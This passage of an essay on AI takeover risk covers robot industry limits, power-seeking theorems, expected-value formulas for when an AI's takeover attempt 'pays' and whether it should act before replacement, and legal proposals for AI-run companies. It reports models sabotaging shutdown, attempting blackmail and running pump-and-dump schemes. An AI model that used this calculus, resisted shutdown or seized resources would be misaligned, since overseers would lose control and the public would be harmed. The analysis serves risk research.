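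These numbers are weak evidence of how much work the robots do. Denain and Rivière think that most buyers of humanoids want them for research or marketing, and PrimeBOT's robots are consumer products that start at about $3,000. Tesla has begun making its Optimus humanoid in California, and TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026) reports that Elon Musk hopes to reach 20,000 a week by 2027. That would be about a million a year, twice what Denain and Rivière think the current supply of reducers allows. Musk also acknowledged that engineers are still working on the robot's reliability and that it struggles to do varied tasks on its own. Producing more robots wouldn't remove either the first problem, which is Lee's obstacle, or the second, which is Cotra's.

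### Experiments that take time

Tougher robots, better hands and Forethought's third stage would all need new science, though yearly doublings would not. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues that intelligence can't speed up science as much as people expect. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he coined that word for the belief that thinking alone solves problems.

Kelly (2017) makes the same argument at greater length. He says nobody can work out how cells age just by reading the literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a physicist 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations run faster than reality only because they leave something out, and people still have to test them against reality. He concludes that AI has to be "embodied in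 the world" to get results.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. No car could make it more than three times as fast. But they add that a more intelligent AI would learn more from each experiment and run more of them at once.

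How much time an AI can save by running tests in parallel depends on the experiment. Suppose engineers want to know whether a new material for robot fingers survives a month of heavy use. If they test one version at a time and need ten attempts, they take ten months. An AI that can test 1,000 versions at once might finish in one month, but no sooner, because each test lasts a month. It would also need 1,000 samples and the machines to test them, so it would be using more physical assets to save time.

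AI can already run some physical experiments itself. Clark (*Import AI 463*, June 2026) describes ENPIRE, NVIDIA software that lets robots repeatedly try something and improve on it without people. He calls it crude. It removes the wait for a human engineer, but experiments still can't go faster than the robot can move. Kelly's claim that AI must be embodied is too strong if he means that it needs its own body, since people in a laboratory can run experiments for it.

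Kelly's argument is strongest against Forethought's third stage, in which atomic-scale machines would build larger things. Forethought argues that smaller things generally take less time to build, and that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. It suggests that robots might eventually double in days or weeks too. But these animals can't make power stations or chip factories, and nobody has built anything like the machines this stage requires.

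Forethought also extends its cost trends to 100 trillion robots, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power. At that scale, its middle estimate is that the number of robots would double in a few hours, and its most aggressive estimate is less than a second. A robot can't build another one in under a second, so the trend must stop holding at some point, but we don't know where.

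### Using human industry while replacing it

In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could be dangerous before it had built its own industrial civilization, because it could "piggyback on human infrastructure". It could run on existing computers, use existing robots to build better robot factories, and use existing laboratories to make its own biological tools, until it no longer needed people.

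An AI could probably use human labour and industry before it had a supply chain of its own. In the first stage Forethought describes, this would happen with people's consent, since companies would be paying for the cameras and robots. Cotra adds that an AI could get some of what it needs by deceiving or coercing people, perhaps in secret.

An AI could start this way, but it would still depend on others for just as long. If electricity generation takes four years to double for the first time, people have four years to notice what the AI is doing and stop supplying it. The AI needs them to keep working throughout, which is easy to arrange while they believe the factories are for their own benefit, but much harder once they don't.

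### What dependence does to the risk

An AI that wants to survive has a reason to keep power stations running and workers alive for as long as it depends on them. In a 2025 Scientific American article, the policy researcher Michael Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the physical systems that could do it, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without people. He says that none of the scenarios his team examined could happen by accident.

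An AI could take control much earlier than that. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team at the research organisation RAND, argues that taking control is far easier than killing everyone, and that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any period. Depending on people doesn't rule out controlling them. Kings depended completely on the farmers who fed them and still ruled them, because the farmers could rarely all stop work together.

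The number of people an AI depends on also matters. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Lee thinks a society in which AI made the major decisions and people followed instructions through earpieces would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace everyone. He thinks it would also need tens of millions of workers, and he doubts people would put up with it. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough. The AI would then have a practical reason to protect those helpers but not the other eight billion people.

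All of this assumes that the AI cares about its future and understands what it depends on. An AI whose goal takes an afternoon may not care whether it has electricity next month. An AI that wants to survive could still be wrong about whether its robots can run a chip factory. The unwritten knowledge that Lee describes makes this mistake more likely, because an AI that had read every manual could easily think it knew enough. Leading models in 2026 were too optimistic about finishing much smaller tasks with the resources they had left. An AI that made the same error about industry might cause its own shutdown within weeks, but only after it had done the harm.

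## What a capable AI with few resources would choose to do

An AI with few resources might try to get more, or it might carry on with its job, trade for what it needs or wait for a better moment. We need some idea of its goals, as well as its abilities and resources, to predict which it will do. Nobody can yet reliably work out an AI's goals from its software, so much of the debate is about how well we can predict its behaviour without knowing them.

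### Why many goals give an AI a reason to want resources

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have reasons to protect themselves, keep their current goals and gather resources. He called these the basic AI drives. For example, a system that cares only about how many paperclips exist will expect fewer of them if someone destroys it or changes its goal, and more if it controls more steel and factories.

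The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Omohundro's drives as tending to increase an agent's influence and freedom of action.

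An AI can do harm in pursuit of a harmless final goal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) mentions an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, uses up the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. Soares's own example is an AI told to cure cancer that kidnaps people to experiment on.

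Benson-Tilsen and Soares also answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligent system will do. Someone playing a much stronger chess program can't predict its next move but can be confident that it will win. Similarly, we might predict that a very capable system would gather resources even if we don't know how.

An AI system with few resources and a demanding goal has a particularly strong reason to want more. A delivery van with too little fuel can't finish its round without more, while one with three times the fuel it needs gains almost nothing from extra. But an AI with few resources may also have the fewest ways to get them.

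### A model of an agent that takes resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can choose there, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. An agent with no resources can halt, but it may be unable to do anything else.

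The agent values each region according to the state it ends up in, and adds up these values:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ is how much the agent values that state. The agent follows whichever feasible plan has the highest total value.

In this model, resources need no upkeep, so having more never hurts. They are valuable whenever the best plan includes an action that requires them.

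Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses in a region and produces more. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but eventually return it. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

Suppose an AI wants to prove theorems in its data centre, and there is a field nearby. With the power it already has, its best result is worth 50. If it covers the field with solar panels, the extra energy raises its result to 70. The paper proves three theorems, which apply to this example as follows:

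- If the AI doesn't care about the field and can build the panels without disturbing its other plans, at least one of its best plans takes energy from the field.
- If the energy also allows a better result than any plan without it, as it does here, all of the AI's best plans take energy from the field.
- If the AI cares a little about the field, it may still take the energy. Say that the best and worst states of the field differ by 15 in value to the AI. It builds the panels, because they gain it 20. If the states differ by 25, the theorem no longer guarantees this.

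A toy version of the model, the Bit Universe, shows what this could mean for people who live in one of the regions. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1.

Suppose people live in a region whose bits are 0110 and like it that way. If the agent cares only about another region, whose bits are 0000, it burns all four of the people's bits and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111. This leaves the people with XXXX. If the agent cares only about the people's region, it burns two bits in the other region and uses the energy to turn the people's region into 1111. The agent values this more than 0110, but it isn't what the people wanted.

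### Trade or force

Some critics of Omohundro expect capable AI systems to cooperate with people, because trade also helps with most goals. In the model, the agent trades only when trade would gain it more than force would. Suppose trading with a town would bring in 40 units, while seizing everything there would bring in 100 but use up 70, for a net gain of 30. The agent trades. If seizing everything used up only 20, the net gain would be 80, and the agent would do that instead.

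Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may be the easiest way for an AI to get resources from people, as long as the AI isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. This is fairly good news about AIs with few resources, since using force is hard for them. But trade could give such an AI more resources, which might make force easier.

Another objection is that space contains so much energy and matter that a powerful AI would leave the Earth alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent with plenty of resources elsewhere would still take the Earth's if it gained more than it used up in collecting them. Sunlight alone delivers about 10 million joules per square metre of land per day. They doubt that collecting such energy would use more resources than it yields, since people have long collected it at a net gain. But people didn't have to fight a more numerous opponent for it,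 and for a weak AI that fight could use more resources than any other part of the effort.

In the model, the agent's actions always have the results it expects, so the model can't represent a fight that the agent might lose. It includes other agents only as reactions that the agent can already predict. The agent also always finds the best plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit would make it "more or less omniscient". The theorems apply only if the agent has a feasible way to take the resources, which an AI with only a message channel may lack.

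### From useful to catastrophic

The theorems are also weaker evidence of danger than they may seem. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three claims:

- Goal realization: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

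Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful, and even people who pursue money rarely try to rule the world.

Thorstad doesn't find it surprising that an agent would strip resources from a region it cares nothing about. He cares little for the welfare of coffee beans, for example, and grinds them up every morning. He argues that the model becomes worrying when the agent cares about people but cares more about something else, and that the model gives no reason to expect this. The agent's designers could make it value the people's region highly, and it would then prefer to move resources there.

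One reply, suggested by the Bit Universe, is that an agent can value a region highly and still be wrong about what would be good for it. But Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show how likely such a mistake is. A better reply is that the designers of current AI systems can't simply type in what a model should value. They reward or penalise its behaviour and hope that it learns the right lesson. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares this to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, after which the puppy might conclude that the bedroom is allowed.

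Thorstad also suggests simple safeguards. For example, an agent could estimate the probability γ that people would not consider an action a moral catastrophe, and multiply the action's value by γ². A dangerous action worth 1,000 with γ = 0.1 would then count as 10, and a harmless one worth 50 with γ = 0.99 would count as about 49, so the agent would choose the harmless one. Multiplying by γ alone wouldn't be enough here, because the dangerous action would still count as 100. The safeguard works only if the estimates are good and training makes the agent use them. The theorems don't settle whether either condition holds.

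### Keeping options open

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a different kind of theorem, about an agent's ability to reach many future states, which is close to what empowerment measures. Suppose an agent can either shut down or go to a junction that leads to three other places. One of these four outcomes is best for the agent, but we don't know which. If we count every way of assigning the rewards to the outcomes, the best one lies beyond the junction in three-quarters of them, and in those cases the agent does better by not shutting down.

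Thorstad objects that designers don't choose an AI's rewards by shuffling them. He adds that the theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, neither of which amounts to taking power over people. He cites results by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, which suggest that much stronger conclusions require assumptions about the designers. With few such assumptions, Gallow shows only that agents would tend to keep their options open, preserve their current goals and leave less to chance.

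A tendency to preserve its goals would make an AI harder to correct, and a tendency to keep its options open could lead it to gather assets. But either tendency may be weak, and a small preference for more options wouldn't justify a dangerous attempt to get them.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to analyse the claim that power helps with most goals, and concludes that it contains some truth but may predict little. One difficulty is that it isn't always clear which of two positions gives an agent more power. A robot in the pump room is more useful than a bank account for replacing the pump but less useful for most other things, so we have to know the AI's goal before we can say which one it would want.

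### Goals that don't repay the cost

Most goals can be achieved more easily and safely than by taking control of the world. Control would help an AI with almost any goal, but attempting to gain it would be extremely difficult and dangerous. An AI that needs a pump replaced can instead hire a plumber for a few hundred dollars. Many goals also end too soon for resources to be worth gathering. For example, an AI that wants to answer a customer within ten seconds gains nothing from acquiring a factory next year.

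A capable AI might not pursue any goal thoroughly. It could manage a shop well because it has learned what shop managers do, without searching for every way to raise profits. It might never consider seizing its suppliers, even if doing so would make the shop more money.

People who worry about AI takeover can reply that taking control might be far easier for a very capable AI than for any person. Some goals also have no natural end. An AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel, and one trying to be as certain as possible that the pump keeps working can always add another guard. So whether trying to take control is worthwhile for an AI depends on its chance of success and how satisfied it already is.

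### When an attempt pays

Suppose that complete success is worth 100 to an AI and failure is worth 0, because people would shut it down. Its present position, which includes everything it expects to achieve now and later without making an attempt, is worth 10. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth 100p on average, so the AI is better off making one only when p is above 10%. If its present position is worth 60, p must be above 60%.

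More generally, with S for success, F for failure and V for the present position, an attempt pays when

p > (V − F) ÷ (S − F)

The threshold also depends on what happens to the AI if it fails. If people would forgive a failed attempt and leave the AI with an outcome worth 5, the threshold falls from 10% to about 5%. If failure would be worse for the AI than having nothing, say −20, the threshold rises to 25%.

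Extra assets change both sides of the comparison, because they make success more likely and give the AI more to lose. The AI might behave as follows as its assets grow:

| Assets | Value of present position | Chance of success | Value of an attempt | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a message channel | 10 | 5% | 5 | carries on |
| some money and a few helpers | 20 | 30% | 30 | makes an attempt |
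| a successful company | 60 | 50% | 50 | carries on |
| much of a country's industry | 80 | 90% | 90 | makes an attempt |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the danger doesn't have to rise or fall steadily with an AI's assets. An AI with a little money could be more dangerous than one with a whole company, though other numbers could change the order.

The chance of success also depends on skill, which can make up for some missing assets, as it did for the chess engine that played without its queen. It depends too on what happens after an AI takes control. If the AI then lost its electricity because nobody maintained the power stations, the attempt would have failed.

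The AI's goals matter even more, because two systems with identical abilities and assets could choose differently. If one values only complete control, its present position is worth 0 to it, and even a tiny chance of gaining control is worth taking. If the other mainly wants to do its job and already does so well, its present position might be worth 97 out of 100, and it would need to be almost certain of success before trying to take control.

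### Acting now or waiting

An AI that expects to gain assets may prefer to wait. But if it waits, its developer might replace it with a newer model first. Suppose that it values only success and gets nothing if it is replaced. Its chance of success is p₀ now and p₁ later, and r is the chance that someone replaces it in between. Acting now is better when

p₀ > (1 − r) p₁

Let p₀ be 5% and p₁ be 20%. If r is 50%, waiting gives the AI a 10% chance, so it waits. If r is 80%, waiting gives it only a 4% chance, so it acts now. The two choices are equally good when r is 75%.

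Frequent replacement could therefore provoke an early attempt but still make people safer. At r = 50%, the AI has a 10% chance of eventually taking control. At r = 80%, it certainly makes an attempt but succeeds only 5% of the time. People get a warning when it fails, though a failed attempt could also do a lot of damage.

Better defences can have a similar effect. If the AI expects people to improve their security so much that its chance of succeeding later will be only 4%, it acts now even if nobody plans to replace it. Warning an AI about future controls long before those controls are ready might therefore be a mistake.

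Waiting is more attractive if the AI's replacement might share its goals. If the replacement shares them with probability s and would also have a 20% chance of success, the value of waiting is (1 − r)p₁ + r s p₁. With r = 80% and s = 50%, this is 12%, so the AI waits. Waiting also becomes more attractive if people keep a copy of the old model and might run it again. According to Arbel and colleagues, Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights (the numbers that training produces), partly because some models behave in ways meant to avoid shutdown.

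These calculations assume that the AI has stable goals, makes at most one attempt, knows the probabilities and chooses the option with the best average result. An AI could depart from any of these assumptions, for example by badly misjudging the odds, as leading models did when they predicted whether they could finish a task with the resources they had left. The calculations show how an agent that meets the assumptions would behave, and they are not evidence that any present system reasons this way.

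### Giving an AI something to lose

If a better present position makes an attempt less attractive, people could make AI systems safer by giving them property. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have written several papers on legal rights for AI, including *AI Rights for Human Safety*. With Yonathan Arbel, another legal scholar, they now propose letting AI systems control property through an algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp".

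An A-corp would be a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owners would have to appear in a public register. The AI in charge would have a secret digital key, and the law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried a valid signature. The AI could also let other AI systems do limited things, such as spend up to $100. In the terms used for the pump example, people would keep legal title to the company while the AI had effective control of its assets.

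Like Omohundro, Arbel and colleagues start from the idea that AI systems need resources for almost any goal, but they treat this need as a source of safety. An AI can't do anything without computing power, so whoever can take its resources away has leverage over it. If an A-corp harmed someone, a court could make it pay damages, leaving the AI with less to spend on its goals. An AI that wanted to keep its resources would then have a reason to obey the law, even if it didn't care about the law itself.

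They also expect A-corps to discourage AI systems from escaping. A copy of an AI that escaped to another computer would still need to buy computing power, and sellers would prefer a registered company that they could sue. If the original AI paid for the copy through its own A-corp, it would have less left for itself. They want registration to become mandatory for AI systems that act in public, because some sellers would otherwise sell computing power without checking who was buying it.

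An obvious criticism is that A-corps would give AI systems the assets whose absence had protected people. An AI could behave well for years while its company grew, then turn on people once it was strong enough, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. Arbel and colleagues reply that a misaligned AI would try to get resources anyway, and that it is better for this to happen where courts can see it and confiscate the proceeds. Breaking the law would also become less attractive as lawful business became more rewarding, and other A-corps that benefited from trade would have a reason to help stop a rogue one.

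We can put their reply and the criticism into the same calculation. Suppose an AI with no assets values its present position at 10 and has a 5% chance of taking control, so it doesn't try. Running an A-corp raises the value of its position to 40. If the company's assets raise its chance of taking control to 20%, it still doesn't try, and it has a much stronger reason not to. If they raise its chance to 50%, it makes the attempt. A-corps therefore help only if the value of lawful business grows faster than the AI's chance of taking control.

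Confiscation also works better against fraud than against a takeover. A company that cheats its customers can expect a court to take the money back, but an AI that succeeded in taking control would no longer have to obey the court. Limits on what an A-corp could buy or run might be more useful against takeover, because they would keep the chance of success low. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or allow an A-corp to grow only if it had a good record. However, an AI planning a treacherous turn would try to build a good record.

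The AI might also have less to lose than the proposal suggests, because the company's human owners could take all of its money as dividends and close it down. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that owners might let a successful AI use some of the assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary. An AI that didn't trust the owners to keep paying would have little reason to value the arrangement.

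Another problem with competition among A-corps is that it would reward the tendency that worried Omohundro, whether or not AI systems had it to begin with. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to run out of money, so those that last would be the ones whose AI managers were best at gathering and guarding resources.

### What AI systems can own now

US law doesn't give AI systems rights of their own, according to the legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote. An AI system therefore can't legally own a bank account or a robot. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, also requires a corporation's directors to be human.

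Wyoming and Tennessee let software help run a company. They recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members can make decisions through a program instead of human managers. Such an organisation can register as a legal entity and own property in its own name. If an AI directed the program, it could effectively control that property without owning it.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that private agreements could let software control a company even under ordinary business law. Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, wants to ban algorithms from running businesses because he thinks such businesses would mostly be useful for crime. An AI can also have effective control more simply, as Luna did when it decided how to spend Andon Labs' money. The A-corp proposal would therefore make an existing kind of control more secure, easier to trace and probably much more common.

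### How models behave when they face shutdown or shortage

Experiments on real models have mostly tested what they do when someone is about to switch them off, which corresponds to a high r in the waiting calculation rather than a small endowment. Arbel and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told o3 to allow "the machine", rather than itself, to be shut down, it resisted less. When they told models that this was their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that had already resisted shutdown resisted more.

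We would expect the result with the only copy if the models cared about being able to continue. But a model may also react to such a message because it has read many stories in which machines fight for survival. Small changes in wording made a large difference, so the results are a poor guide to what the same model would do in a real job. Anthropic researchers similarly found that models will attempt blackmail to avoid shutdown, but only under certain conditions.

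There is also some evidence of models gaining resources by harmful means. Arbel and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents that had learned to trade shares developed "pump-and-dump" schemes, pushing up a price and then selling, although nobody had asked them to. Their training presumably rewarded making money, so the study shows agents pursuing a given goal in a harmful way, but it doesn't show that an AI with an unrelated goal would start to gather money.

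Andon Labs' low-battery test comes closer to testing how a model acts when resources are short. In it, Claude Opus 4.1 gave away a confidential picture, perhaps unknowingly. Luna had months to build up resources but often waited for prompts. These are single cases involving particular models, and they suggest opposite conclusions, so they are very weak evidence of how a resource-poor system would behave.

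A better experiment would give the same model the same job with either plenty of computing time or too little. The model could ask for more time, and it would also have access to extra time that it had no permission to use. The researchers could then count how often it asked, gave up or used the extra time without permission. If it did the last much more often when it was short of time, that would support Omohundro's argument for at least one model. The researchers would also have to repeat the test without any threat of shutdown to tell whether the model was reacting to the shortage or to the threat.
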